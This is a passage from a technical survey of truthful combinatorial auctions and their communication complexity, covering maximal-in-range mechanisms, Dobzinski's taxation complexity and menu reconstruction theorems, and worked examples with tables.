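Randomised truthful mechanisms do far better. Ron and colleagues report that one guarantees order 1/√m for general valuations, which closes the gap. For submodular bidders, universally truthful mechanisms came within a factor of order log² m of the optimum in 2006 and log m in 2012. Dobzinski's *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (2016) reduced this factor to √(log m), also for XOS bidders.

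*Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla, 2020) then reached approximation ratios of (log log m)² for XOS and submodular bidders and (log log m)³ for subadditive ones. The mechanism searches for a good price for each item. It starts with about log m candidate prices per item, each twice the one before, and randomly assigns each bidder to one of about log log m rounds. In each round, it offers the items to that round's bidders at the middle candidate prices. If an item sells, the mechanism discards the lower half of its candidates, and otherwise the upper half. After the last halving, one price per item is left for the final round.

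Only one round, chosen at random in advance, allocates the items, and the others are practice runs. Each bidder takes part in one round, at prices that depend only on earlier bidders, so they have no reason to lie. A bidder has roughly a 1 in log log m chance of landing in any given round, and that round has about the same chance of being the real one, which accounts for the square. For subadditive bidders, the guarantee is weaker by a third factor of log log m, because even the best item prices available to the proof may fall short by that factor. Bidders must be assigned to rounds at random because a fixed assignment might put all the important ones in practice rounds.

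Rubinstein and Singla's *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (October 2026) reduced the factor for XOS bidders to log log m. These results are asymptotic. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring constants and auctions of a handful of items, (log log m)² is smaller than √(log m) only above 2^65,536 items, while the new factor of log log m is smaller above 65,536. Nobody has yet found a universally truthful mechanism that guarantees a constant fraction for all these bidders.

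### Why approximate VCG fails

One obvious way to try to make a good protocol truthful is to keep its allocation and charge VCG payments. Suppose the auctioneer hands out items one by one, giving each to the bidder who gains most from it. This guarantees at least half the optimal welfare when bidders are submodular. Alice values item a, item b, or both together at 10, while Bob values a at 9 and has no use for b. The auctioneer first gives a to Alice. Neither bidder then gains anything from b, so welfare is 10, but giving b to Alice and a to Bob would yield 19.

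Under the VCG formula, Alice pays 9, the value Bob could have had without her, and her utility is 1. If she claims that a is worth only 8 to her, Bob gets a and she gets b. Bob then loses nothing because of her, so she pays nothing and her utility is 10.

Alice's lie also raises welfare from 10 to 19. Her utility rises with total welfare, so when the auctioneer misses the best allocation, she gains by steering the auctioneer to it. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) points out that this is the only reason to lie in an auction of this kind.

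Lying is not harmless, however, because which lie helps a bidder depends on what the others report. In their example, a flawed auction sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then do better to bid below Alice, and Carol may end up with the item. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so the outcome depends on their guesses about each other.

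### Optimising exactly over fewer allocations

The repair is to choose a limited set of allocations before anyone bids and always pick the best one in that set. The VCG proof still applies, because no lie can lead to a better allocation within the set. Researchers call such mechanisms maximal-in-range. The simplest considers only allocations that give all the items to one bidder, so it is a second-price auction for the whole bundle.

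Nisan and Ronen proved that this is essentially the only way to make VCG payments work with general valuations. Suppose a truthful auction with these payments can produce an allocation y but chooses a worse one when the bidders' valuations are v. Now suppose the bidders, one at a time, raise their value for their share of y to an enormous number. Once all of them have done so, a truthful auction must choose y. The bidders then return to v one at a time. At each step, y is still the best allocation the auction can produce, and the bidder who has just returned could get y by exaggerating again, so a truthful auction must keep choosing it. The auction therefore chooses y at v, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem makes an exception for ties, which affect a negligible share of valuations.

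The repair also produces odd results. For any allocation outside the permitted set, suppose each bidder wants exactly the items it gives them and nothing else. No two bidders want the same item, yet the auction fails to give at least one item to the only bidder who wants it.

Even so, a well-chosen set can give a reasonable guarantee. In 2005 Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira allowed the auctioneer either to give everything to one bidder or to give each bidder at most one item. Each bidder has to report only m + 1 values. For subadditive valuations, this comes within a factor 2√m of the optimum, by a short argument about the optimal allocation:

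- If bidders who receive at least √m items account for half the optimal welfare, one of them has at least a 1/(2√m) share of the optimum, since there are at most √m such bidders. Giving that bidder everything is enough.
- Otherwise, bidders with fewer than √m items account for at least half. By subadditivity, each of them has a single item worth at least 1/√m of their bundle, so giving them those items is enough.

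For general valuations, where a single item may be worthless without the others, an earlier mechanism divided the items into k chunks and never split a chunk, so a bidder could receive only 2^k different bundles. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) improved this mechanism by using many partitions instead of one. It chose about 2^k random partitions, up to a constant in the exponent, so that for every set of at most 4k items, some partition puts each item in a different chunk. The mechanism can therefore allocate any 4k items in the best possible way.

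The welfare guarantee comes from splitting the bidders into large bidders, who receive more than 2k items in the optimal allocation, and small bidders, who receive at most 2k. There are at most m/(2k) large bidders, so giving every item to the best one secures at least 2k/m of their combined welfare. The small bidders fit into about m/(2k) groups, each receiving at most 4k items in total, so serving the best group optimally secures about 2k/m of the small bidders' combined welfare. The better of these two options is worth at least about k/m of the optimum.

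Qiu and Weinberg proved that this trade-off is the best possible for general valuations. The best approximation factor a maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee with 2^k bits is of order m/k, where k is at least of order log m. Halving that factor requires doubling k, which squares the number of bits. For submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations, their mechanism achieves a factor of order √(m/k), and their lower bound is of order √(m/(k log(m/k))). With polynomial communication, these two bounds differ by a factor of order √(log m).

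Their lower bounds work because a set of allocations with a good guarantee must be varied enough to contain a hard communication problem. Earlier proofs required finding a group of bidders and items for which the set contained every possible allocation. For submodular valuations, that approach could rule out only factors below about m^(1/3). Qiu and Weinberg raised the bound to about √m by finding a weaker structure that was still hard enough.

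No deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication has beaten the best maximal-in-range mechanism of its time, and some researchers conjecture that none can. This record is some evidence for the conjecture, but it may also reflect how few other ways there are to design truthful mechanisms.

### The attempt to classify every truthful mechanism

If every truthful mechanism were maximal-in-range, or close to it, these lower bounds would settle the matter. Economics offered a model for such a proof. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may value them in any way at all, every truthful mechanism is an affine maximiser. It chooses the outcome A that maximises

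v₀(A) + c₁v₁(A) + … + cₙvₙ(A),

where the weights cᵢ and the bonus v₀(A) for each outcome are fixed in advance. Affine maximisers can favour some bidders or outcomes, but Qiu and Weinberg show that this does not help with worst-case welfare. Whenever one guarantees some fraction of the optimum for any of the four richer classes, the plain maximal-in-range mechanism over the same allocations guarantees it too.

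Roberts's theorem does not cover auctions, because bidders are always indifferent between allocations that give them the same bundle. In 2003 Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan proved in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* that truthful auctions must be "almost" affine maximisers if they satisfy an independence condition. Roughly, the condition allows the outcome to switch from one allocation to another only if some bidder's comparison of those two has changed. It can be assumed without loss of generality when there are two bidders and the auction must allocate every item, but in general it excludes some truthful auctions.

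A full classification of truthful mechanisms has to include some that are not affine maximisers, such as posted-price auctions. Suppose a seller offers one item for 2, first to Alice and then to Bob. Alice gets it whenever she values it at 2 or more, even if Bob values it at a million. An affine maximiser that gave Bob's value any weight would let him win once his value was high enough, and one that gave it no weight could not let him decide whether to buy when Alice declines.

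Stranger examples exist, and Ron and colleagues judge that later work pushed the classification approach roughly to its limit. Dobzinski called such classifications "notoriously hard" even for deterministic mechanisms and close to hopeless for randomised ones. A classification is also more than we need to prove that good truthful auctions require a lot of communication. It is enough to find one property that they all share and that auctions with little communication cannot have.

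## 2016: The number of possible menus bounds communication from below

Dobzinski found that if the possible valuations are varied enough, a mechanism that uses few bits can present only a limited number of different menus. Proving that good truthful auctions need many menus therefore also proves that they need a lot of communication.

### Counting menus

Let A be a truthful mechanism, and let 𝓜ᵢ be the set of all menus that bidder i might face as the other bidders' valuations vary. The **taxation complexity** of A is

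tax(A) = max over i of log₂ |𝓜ᵢ|.

This is the number of bits needed to identify which menu a bidder faces, for the bidder with the most possible menus. The menus are the monotone ones described earlier, with a price of 0 for the empty bundle.

Taxation complexity depends on the number of possible menus, not on their length. Suppose a seller offers 30 items to Bob alone, at prices fixed in advance, with a separate price for every bundle. Bob's menu has more than a billion entries, but it is the only menu he can face, so the taxation complexity is log₂ 1 = 0. If the seller instead offers him a single item at one of 1,024 prices, depending on what Alice reports, each menu has only one price on it, but there are 1,024 possible menus, so the taxation complexity is log₂ 1,024 = 10.

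Taxation complexity differs greatly between auctions. When a seller posts a fixed price for each of m items and serves Alice before Bob, Bob's menu depends only on which items Alice leaves. There are at most 2^m possibilities, so the taxation complexity is at most m. In a two-bidder VCG auction, each possible valuation of Alice's gives Bob a different menu. With 30 items, the valuations from the disjointness example alone, in which Alice assigns 0 or 1 to each bundle of 15 items, produce 2^155,117,520 menus.

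The menus depend only on the rule that turns valuations into allocations and payments, so they can be counted without considering which protocol the bidders use to carry out that rule.

### A separate transcript for each menu

The simplest version of the theorem is that if A is truthful for general valuations, and every menu gives every bundle a finite price, then

tax(A) ≤ cc(A) + 1.

Any deterministic mechanism that guarantees some fraction of the optimum meets the condition on prices, because a bidder who wants only one bundle must be able to get it if they value it highly enough.

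The proof starts with a protocol for A that uses the fewest bits and adds a final bit, with bidder i sending 1 if its utility, or profit, is positive and 0 otherwise. The new protocol uses cc(A) + 1 bits. The extra bit changes neither the allocation nor the payments, so the menus stay the same.

Next, for each menu π that bidder i might face, choose some valuations of the other bidders that produce it and call them w_π. Pair them with a bidder i who values every bundle at exactly its price on this menu:

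u_π(S) = π(S) for every S.

This is a legitimate valuation because the menu is monotone and starts at 0. On the input (u_π, w_π), every bundle gives bidder i a profit of 0, so the last bit is 0.

Now suppose that two different menus, π and π′, lead to the same transcript. By the exchange property, the crossed pairs (u_π, w_π′) and (u_π′, w_π) lead to that transcript too, so both must end in 0. But the menus differ on some bundle S, and we can name them so that π(S) > π′(S). Consider the bidder with valuation u_π who faces menu π′. Buying S would bring a profit of

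u_π(S) − π′(S) = π(S) − π′(S) > 0.

By the taxation principle, this bidder gets a favourite bundle, which is at least as profitable as S. The last bit is therefore 1, which is a contradiction.

So every menu has its own transcript. The protocol has at most 2^(cc(A)+1) transcripts, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The menus' transcripts all end in 0, so there are at most 2^cc(A) of them, and the bound holds without the extra 1.

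Dobzinski's printed proof has the right profit but assigns it to the wrong crossed pair, in which the bidder's valuation is π′ and the menu is π. The VCG auction for items a and b shows why it matters which pair gets the profit. If Alice values a at 3, b at 2 and both at 4, Bob faces the menu π in the table. If she values a at 2, b at 1 and both at 3, he faces π′.

| Bundle | Price on π | Price on π′ | Profit if Bob's values equal π and he faces π′ | Profit if Bob's values equal π′ and he faces π |
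|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Bob sends the bit 0 when his values match his own menu. In the first crossed pair he buys both items, makes a profit of 1 and sends 1, which rules out a shared transcript. In the second he cannot make a profit, so he sends 0 again and the pair does not rule out a shared transcript.

The table also shows where the proof uses truthfulness. An ordinary protocol could give Bob just item b in the first crossed pair, for a profit of 0, and the last bit would not change. A truthful mechanism cannot do this, because both items together would now give him a higher profit.

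Dobzinski gives an example in which the bound is almost exact. Alice rounds her value for an item to an integer t between 1 and 2^c and sends it in c bits. Bob answers with one bit, buying the item for t if he values it at least that much and getting nothing otherwise. Alice never gets or pays anything, so she has no reason to lie, and Bob does best by answering honestly. There are 2^c possible menus, so the taxation complexity is c, while the communication is c + 1 bits. With c = 10, there are 1,024 possible menus and the bidders exchange 11 bits.

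A mechanism with few menus can need a lot of communication, for example because its tie-breaking is complicated, so the number of menus alone does not bound communication from above.

### The menu verification problem

The basic proof needs a bidder whose valuation copies a menu, and such a bidder may not exist. A menu with infinite prices is not a valuation. If the auction allows only some class of valuations, the copy may fall outside that class. In the example above, if Bob copies π, he values the pair at 4 but the separate items at 2 and 1, so his valuation is not even subadditive.

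Dobzinski avoids this problem by separating the counting argument from the mechanism. In the menu verification problem, the other bidders hold valuations that determine a menu π, and bidder i holds a function f that assigns a number or infinity to every bundle. Like a menu, f is 0 on the empty bundle and never falls as a bundle grows. Its finite values are at most B, where B is a positive number at least as large as every finite price that bidder i might face. The function need not belong to the class of valuations that A admits. The bidders must determine whether f(S) > π(S) for some bundle S, and end their protocol with the bit 1 if so and 0 if not.

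Suppose a protocol solves this problem with q bits. For each menu π, let bidder i hold f = π and let the others hold valuations that produce π. The answer is 0. If the inputs for two different menus π and π′ shared a transcript, the answer would also be 0 after swapping bidder i's input between them. But the menus differ on some bundle S, say π(S) > π′(S), so the correct answer for f = π against the menu π′ is 1. Each menu therefore again has its own transcript ending in 0. There are at most 2^(q−1) such transcripts, so bidder i can face at most 2^(q−1) menus.

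The remaining step is to use A to solve the problem with little communication. Bidder i converts f into a valuation that A accepts, the bidders run A, and bidder i works out the answer from the bundle it wins and the price it pays.

For general valuations, bidder i uses

v(S) = f(S) if f(S) is finite, and v(S) = 3B otherwise.

After A has finished, bidder i sends 1 if its profit is positive and 0 if not. This answer is correct in both possible cases. If f(S) is infinite for some bundle S for sale at a finite price, the correct answer is 1, and bidder i sends 1 because S brings a profit of at least 3B − B = 2B, which guarantees that it wins something profitable. If there is no such bundle, every bundle for sale has v(S) = f(S), so the favourite is profitable exactly when f(S) exceeds the price of S for some bundle S. The procedure takes cc(A) + 1 bits, so tax(A) ≤ cc(A), even when some prices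 are infinite.

### Valuations for the narrower classes

For subadditive valuations, bidder i can take the same v and add its largest value, v(M), to the value of every non-empty bundle. The values of any two non-empty bundles now sum to at least 2v(M), and no bundle is worth more than 2v(M), so the new valuation is subadditive. The added constant does not affect comparisons between non-empty bundles, and bidder i subtracts it before deciding which bit to send.

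To test π in the example, Bob adds 4 to every value and behaves as if a were worth 6, b worth 5 and the two together worth 8. Under π′, he would make a profit of 4 from a, 4 from b or 5 from both, so he buys both for 3. Since 8 − 4 = 4 is more than 3, he sends 1. The bound is again tax(A) ≤ cc(A), and Ron and colleagues note that the same proof works for every class that contains the subadditive valuations.

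For XOS valuations, Dobzinski tests one bundle size r at a time. Each bundle T of size r gets its own additive clause, which gives every item in T the value f(T)/r + 3B, with 2B replacing f(T) if f(T) is infinite, and every other item 0. The extra 3B per item ensures that bidder i never buys fewer than r items if some bundle of size r is for sale. A larger bundle is worth only as much as the best bundle of size r inside it and costs at least as much, so bidder i gains nothing from the additional items. Subtracting 3Br from the value of the purchase shows whether f exceeds the menu at this size. The bidders run A once for each of the m sizes, which gives tax(A) ≤ m(cc(A) + 1).

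Submodular valuations are harder to handle because they must have decreasing returns. Suppose bidder i values all pairs of the four items a, b, c and d equally, except that c and d together are worth 5 more. Suppose also, as in the XOS test, that a larger bundle is worth as much as the best pair inside it. Then d adds nothing to {a, b} but adds 5 to {a, b, c}, so the valuation is not submodular.

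Dobzinski therefore fixes both a size k and a price w, and lists the bundles T of size k for which f(T) = w. With t = 2^(m+1)·B, bidder i's valuation is

- |S|·t if S has fewer than k items,
- k·t if S contains a listed bundle (or is one itself),
- (k − 1/2^|S|)·t otherwise.

A bundle of the third kind falls short of k·t by t/2^|S|. Each additional item either halves this shortfall or removes it, so no item adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller one inside it. The smallest shortfall is at least 2B, which is more than any finite price. So if a listed bundle is for sale, bidder i will buy a bundle that contains a listed bundle, at the lowest available price, and can compare that price with w. This procedure takes d·m runs of A, where d is the number of different prices that appear on the menus.

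Dobzinski's bounds are as follows.

| A is truthful for | Bound on tax(A) | Runs of A in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| General valuations | cc(A) | 1 |
| Subadditive valuations | cc(A) | 1 |
| XOS valuations | m(cc(A) + 1) | m |
| Submodular valuations | d·m(cc(A) + 1) | d·m |

The factor m is not needed for XOS valuations. Take the valuation v from the general case, which is never larger than 3B, and add 3mB to every non-empty bundle. For each non-empty bundle S, use a clause that divides S's new value equally among its items. This clause gives S its new value, and it gives any bundle containing S no more than that bundle is worth. A bundle T that contains only some of the items in S gets at most (m − 1)/m of 3mB + 3B, which is less than 3mB and so less than T's new value. The new valuation is therefore XOS, and one run of A is enough, as in the subadditive case, so tax(A) ≤ cc(A) for XOS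 valuations too. Ron and colleagues use the weaker bound cc(A) ≥ tax(A)/m − 1, because a factor of m makes no difference when the number of bits is exponential.

The factor d is a more serious problem. If all prices are integers from 0 to m, d is at most m + 1 and the submodular bound is still useful. But if prices have m binary digits, d can be as large as 2^m, and the theorem permits exponential taxation complexity even when communication is polynomial. Dobzinski asked whether a polynomial in cc(A) and m could replace this bound. The question still appears to be open. Ron and colleagues restate the theorem only for classes that contain the XOS or subadditive valuations, and Qiu, reviewing the framework in October 2026, reports no improvement for submodular ones.

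The gap affects few known mechanisms. Dobzinski observes that most auctions in the literature, including posted-price and maximal-in-range mechanisms, are truthful for general valuations. Their designers assume submodularity or a similar property only to prove that welfare is high. For these auctions, tax(A) ≤ cc(A) holds without any factor d.

### Gross substitutes: few bits but many menus

The theorem fails for gross substitutes valuations. A VCG auction with two such bidders, Alice and Bob, whose values are integers no larger than m, needs only polynomial communication. But each of Alice's possible valuations gives Bob a different menu, so the taxation complexity is at least the logarithm of the number of gross substitutes valuations.

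Dobzinski bounds this number using matroids. A matroid is a collection of sets of items, called "independent" sets, that satisfies two rules. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is larger than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another independent set. The rank of a bundle is the size of the largest independent set inside it. Every rank function is a gross substitutes valuation, so there are at least as many of these valuations as there are matroids.

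Dobzinski cites a 1974 paper by Donald Knuth for a lower bound of 2^C(m, m/2)/m! on the number of matroids, where C(m, m/2) is the number of bundles with half the items. The exponent is missing a divisor of 2m. Knuth's construction gives 2^(C(m, m/2)/(2m)) matroids, according to *On the number of matroids* (Bansal, Pendavingh and van der Pol, 2012), which also proves that the logarithm of the total number is at most about 2C(m, m/2)/m. Even after the division by m!, Dobzinski's formula therefore exceeds the total number of matroids for large m.

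A slightly better construction, which Bansal and colleagues also describe, shows why there are so many. Value every bundle at its number of items, up to a maximum of m/2, and then lower the value of some bundles of exactly m/2 items by 1. This gives a rank function if no two of the lowered bundles differ by swapping a single item. To find many suitable bundles, number the items from 1 to m, add up the numbers in each bundle of m/2 items, and group these bundles by the remainder when the sum is divided by m. Swapping one item changes the remainder, so no two bundles in the same group differ by a single swap. One of the m groups must contain at least C(m, m/2)/m bundles, and each choice of which ones to lower gives a different valuation.

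With four items, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} have sums 3 and 7, which both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice can independently value each pair at 1 or 2, which gives four valuations. With 30 items, the largest group has at least 5,170,584 bundles, so the taxation complexity is at least 5,170,584 bits. Knuth's version gives 2,585,292, and the exponent in Dobzinski's paper would be 155,117,520. The conclusion holds after the correction, because the taxation complexity still grows exponentially while the communication is polynomial.

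### Why richer valuations restore the bound

The proof fails for gross substitutes because no gross substitutes bidder can copy or test the menus. If Alice has decreasing returns, each additional item Bob takes raises his VCG price by more, because she has fewer items left and loses more value. A bidder who copied such a menu would treat the items as complements, which a gross substitutes bidder never does. The modified valuations that work for the richer classes are not gross substitutes either. The auction therefore excludes the bidders for whom the protocol would have to distinguish every menu. The protocol only has to find a favourite bundle for a bidder whose preferences respond well to item prices, which is possible without determining most of the prices on the menu.

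The bound holds for submodular, XOS, subadditive and general valuations, even though these classes all include the gross substitutes valuations. Dobzinski explains that the efficient protocols for gross substitutes stop being truthful when bidders can have richer valuations. Bidders then have more ways to deviate, and a search designed for gross substitutes can miss a bundle that a bidder with a richer valuation would prefer. To keep the auction truthful, a designer must either allow enough communication to distinguish the menus or use a rule that produces fewer of them.

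For VCG with submodular bidders, the matroid valuations still give a taxation complexity of exponentially many bits. Their menus contain only integer prices from 0 to m/2, so the factor d is small. The submodular version of the theorem therefore gives another proof that exact VCG needs exponential communication for these bidders.

It is also not enough for only one bidder to have rich valuations. Ron and colleagues give the example of a single-minded Alice and an XOS Bob. Alice announces the bundle S she wants and its value to her. Bob then works out whether welfare is higher if she gets S and he gets the rest, or if he gets everything. He replies with the better allocation and, if Alice wins, the price of S. This protocol implements VCG with polynomial communication, even though Bob's valuations can give Alice so many different menus that specifying one takes exponentially many bits. The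 proof fails because Alice can want only one bundle, so she cannot test a whole menu at once. To bound tax(A), the maximum over all bidders, the theorem needs every bidder to have a rich enough class of valuations.

### Menus of lotteries

A second exception arises when honesty only has to maximise a bidder's expected utility. In 2005 Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy designed a mechanism of this kind for general valuations, with polynomial communication and a welfare guarantee of order 1/√m. It first lets bidders hold fractions of bundles. If x(i, S) is the fraction of bundle S that goes to bidder i, the mechanism maximises

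sum over i and S of x(i, S)·vᵢ(S),

subject to the conditions that no fraction is negative, no bidder's fractions add up to more than 1, and the fractions that use any one item add up to at most 1.

Bidders cannot receive fractions of bundles, so the mechanism divides the solution by a number α of order √m. The resulting fractions are small enough to serve as probabilities in a lottery over allocations of whole bundles, and each bidder's expected value is 1/α of its value in the fractional solution. The mechanism chooses the best of a fixed set of lotteries, so VCG payments make truthful bidding optimal in expectation.

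A bidder's menu now lists lotteries with their prices. To show that there are too many menus, Dobzinski looks at the lottery that gives Bob bundle S with probability 1/α and nothing otherwise. Suppose Alice's valuation v is strictly monotone, meaning that every additional item is worth something to her, and suppose Bob wants only S and values it at 2v(M). The best fractional solution then gives all of S to Bob and the other items to Alice. The VCG price of Bob's lottery is

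(v(M) − v(M∖S))/α.

As in an ordinary VCG auction, these prices reveal Alice's entire valuation. She could value each bundle at the number of items in it, except that any half-sized bundle might be worth half a unit less. This already gives 2^C(m, m/2) strictly monotone valuations, each with a different menu. The taxation complexity is therefore exponential, even though the communication is polynomial.

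Bidders in this auction can have any valuation over bundles, but they must value a lottery at the average value of the bundles it might deliver. The price of a lottery on the menu does not have to be such an average, so a bidder's values generally cannot match the price of every lottery at once. The basic proof requires such a match. The theorem still covers universally truthful mechanisms, because it applies separately to each of the deterministic mechanisms they choose from.

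Dobzinski left open which domains of valuations guarantee few menus when communication is low. He offered the "wild speculation" that truthfulness severely limits welfare in those domains and does little harm in the others. Gross substitutes auctions, where VCG needs little communication, fit the second half of this idea. Some mechanisms that are truthful in expectation also come very close to the best guarantees possible without the truthfulness requirement. The first half of the speculation requires a proof that good deterministic auctions for richer valuations need many menus, which nobody had in 2016.

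## 2016: Rebuilding a protocol from menus, prices and tie-breaking

When valuations are rich enough, a truthful auction that uses few bits can have only a limited number of menus. Dobzinski also found that the converse almost holds. If an auction has few possible menus, the bidders can run it with few bits unless they need many bits to break ties or, when there are at least three bidders, to work out a price. Without these exceptions, the number of menus would determine, up to a polynomial factor, how much communication an auction needs.

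### Two bidders can exchange menus

The rules of an auction are public, so Alice and Bob can agree in advance on a numbered list of all the menus that each of them might face. Bob's menu depends only on Alice's valuation, so Alice knows its number, and Bob likewise knows the number of Alice's menu. This suggests a simple protocol:

1. Alice sends the number of Bob's menu and Bob sends the number of Alice's, using at most tax(A) bits each.
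2. Each bidder finds a favourite bundle on the menu they face and names it with m bits, one for each item.
3. Each bidder receives that bundle and pays its price.

In the earlier VCG auction for items a and b, Alice and Bob would exchange the index numbers of their two menus, and then Bob would name a and Alice would name b. The protocol uses 2(tax(A) + m) bits, so an auction with 30 items and 1,024 possible menus for each bidder would need 80 bits.

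The protocol works if each bidder has only one favourite bundle. If several bundles are equally good, the auction's rule may require a particular one, and the choice may depend on the other bidder's valuation. Let tie(A) be the number of bits the bidders need to determine the allocation when they all know every menu but each knows only their own valuation. Then

cc(A) ≤ 2(tax(A) + m) + tie(A).

The 2m bits are not strictly necessary here, because tie(A) already includes the communication needed to announce who gets what. They become useful when Dobzinski modifies the protocol to make honesty a dominant strategy.

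For general valuations, cc(A) is also at least the average of tax(A) and tie(A). We already know that tax(A) ≤ cc(A), and tie(A) ≤ cc(A) because the bidders can ignore the menus and run the original protocol.

In a two-bidder VCG auction with a fixed rule for choosing among optimal allocations, tie(A) is 0. Each bidder's menu reveals the other's entire valuation, so anyone who knows both menus can compute the allocation without further communication.

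### Breaking a tie can take exponential communication

Dobzinski gives an example at the opposite extreme. Alice never receives anything, while Bob can have either item a or item b for free, but no other bundle. He gets whichever he values more. If he values them equally, the outcome depends on both bidders' valuations. If either bidder values some bundle at anything other than 0 or 1, Bob gets a. Otherwise, he gets a if some bundle of exactly half the items is worth 1 to both bidders, and b if not.

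This auction is truthful, because Bob always gets a favourite from a fixed menu and Alice has nothing to gain or lose. Bob has only one possible menu, so the taxation complexity is log₂ 1 = 0. (Dobzinski's paper gives it as 1, which is the number of menus and not its logarithm.)

Suppose there are at least four items and, as in the disjointness example, each bidder has a private list of the half-sized bundles they value at 1. Bob values a and b at 0, so he is indifferent between them, and he gets a exactly when the two lists overlap. To find out which item he gets, the bidders have to solve set disjointness, which takes exponential communication even though neither bidder cares about the answer.

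The paper's tie-breaking rule requires only a half-sized bundle that both bidders value equally, so a bundle worth 0 to both would also count. The reduction from disjointness needs the common value to be 1. As printed, the rule tests whether Bob's list is the exact complement of Alice's. This is a version of the equality problem, which is as hard as disjointness for a deterministic protocol but easy for bidders who share random bits.

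If the auction instead gave Bob item a whenever he was indifferent, he could announce his item with a single bit. The menu and both bidders' utilities would stay the same. The two auctions have the same number of menus, so no polynomial in tax(A), m and n can bound cc(A) from above.

### Three or more bidders have to discover the menu

Alice and Carol may each know too little alone to send the number of Bob's menu, as the VCG example with Carol showed. Let price(A) be the largest number of bits that the other n − 1 bidders might need to find the price of one bundle on the remaining bidder's menu. Alice and Carol could work out Bob's prices one at a time, but they would have to do this for every bundle.

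By Dobzinski's **menu reconstruction theorem**, the other bidders can identify the whole menu using poly(tax(A), price(A), m, n) bits. The proof does not require rich valuations, and it works outside auctions if m is replaced by the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes.

The bidders start with the public list of menus that Bob might face, which has at most 2^tax(A) entries. They keep a menu "live" until they learn something that rules it out. At the start of each round, they look up the commonest price of every bundle S among the live menus, which takes no communication. What they do next depends on how common these prices are:

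- **Some bundle has no price that at least half of the live menus share.** The bidders compute the true price of this bundle, using at most price(A) bits, and discard every menu with a different price. Fewer than half of the menus remain.
- **Every bundle has a price that at least half of the live menus share.** The bidders search for a bundle whose true price differs from its commonest price. If they find one, they discard all the menus with the commonest price for that bundle, which are at least half of the list. If no such bundle exists, every true price is the commonest one, and they have identified the menu.

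Each round at least halves the list or ends the search, so the bidders need at most tax(A) rounds.

### Halving a list of eight menus

Suppose Bob might face any of the eight menus below. His true menu is number 7, but Alice and Carol do not know this yet.

| Menu | Price of a | Price of b | Price of both | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Discarded in round 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Discarded in round 1 |
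| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Discarded in round 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Discarded in round 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Discarded in round 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Discarded in round 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Identified |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Discarded in round 2 |

In round 1, the most common prices are 1 for a, 2 for b and 3 for both, and each appears in at least four of the eight menus. Alice and Carol therefore search for a bundle whose price differs from its most common one. Suppose they find that a does not cost 1, which rules out menus 1 to 5.

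The three remaining menus all have different prices for the pair, so no price appears in half of them. Alice and Carol compute the true price, which is 4, and only menu 7 is left.

If the true menu had been number 3, the search in round 1 would have found nothing. Alice and Carol would then have known at once that Bob's prices were 1, 2 and 3.

### Turning the search into disjointness

With two items, the bidders could check each bundle in turn, but with many items they need a quicker way to find an exception, meaning a bundle whose true price differs from its most common price. Dobzinski turns this search into a disjointness problem, using the transcripts of the protocols that compute single prices.

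Each element of the disjointness problem pairs a bundle S with a transcript that would end with a price for S other than the most common one. Alice includes a pair in her set if her valuation is compatible with the transcript, meaning that the protocol would produce it for her valuation and some possible valuations of the other bidders involved. Carol and any other bidders construct their sets the same way, and nobody has to communicate to do so.

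If all the sets include the same pair, applying the exchange property to one bidder at a time shows that the bidders' actual valuations produce that pair's transcript, so its bundle is an exception. Conversely, the actual transcript for any exception is compatible with every bidder's valuation, so the pair formed by that bundle and its transcript belongs to all the sets. Each bundle has only one actual transcript, so the sets share exactly one pair for each exception.

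There can be up to 2^(m + price(A)) elements, so ordinary disjointness would take exponential communication. Disjointness takes much less communication if the sets can share only a few elements, but a menu may have a huge number of exceptions.

### Sampling leaves only a few exceptions

The bidders can reduce the number of exceptions by examining only a random sample of bundles. The right sample size depends on how many exceptions there are, so they first look for menus with between 2^(m−1) and 2^m exceptions, then for those with half as many, and so on down to a single exception.

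Suppose there are N live menus, and the bidders have already ruled out all those with more than t exceptions. They now want to test whether the true menu has between t/2 and t. They include each bundle in the sample with probability 4 ln N / t, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a menu with at least t/2 exceptions, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − 4 ln N / t)^(t/2) ≤ e^(−2 ln N) = 1/N².

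If a menu has at most t exceptions, the sample contains at most 4 ln N of them on average. By a standard bound on sums of independent random choices, the chance that it contains more than 8 ln N is at most N^(−4/3). Adding up the chances of failure over all N menus gives a total of at most 1/N + N^(−1/3).

For example, suppose there are 1,024 live menus and t = 2^20, a little over a million. The sample then contains about one bundle in 38,000. If a menu has between half a million and a million exceptions, about 14 to 28 of them are in the sample on average. With probability about 90%, a random sample includes at least one exception for every such menu and at most 55 for any live menu.

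The protocol can be made deterministic. When four or more menus are left, a random sample fails with probability below 1, so a suitable sample must exist, and the bidders can agree in advance on a rule for choosing it. When only two or three menus are left, they can look at the price of a bundle on which these menus differ. If t is at most 4 ln N, they can include every bundle instead of sampling.

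If the sample's disjointness problem has a common element, the bidders have found an exception and can discard at least half of the menus. Otherwise, they rule out menus with between t/2 and t exceptions and halve t. They try at most m + 1 values of t, and if they never find an exception, none exists.

### Disjointness with few intersections

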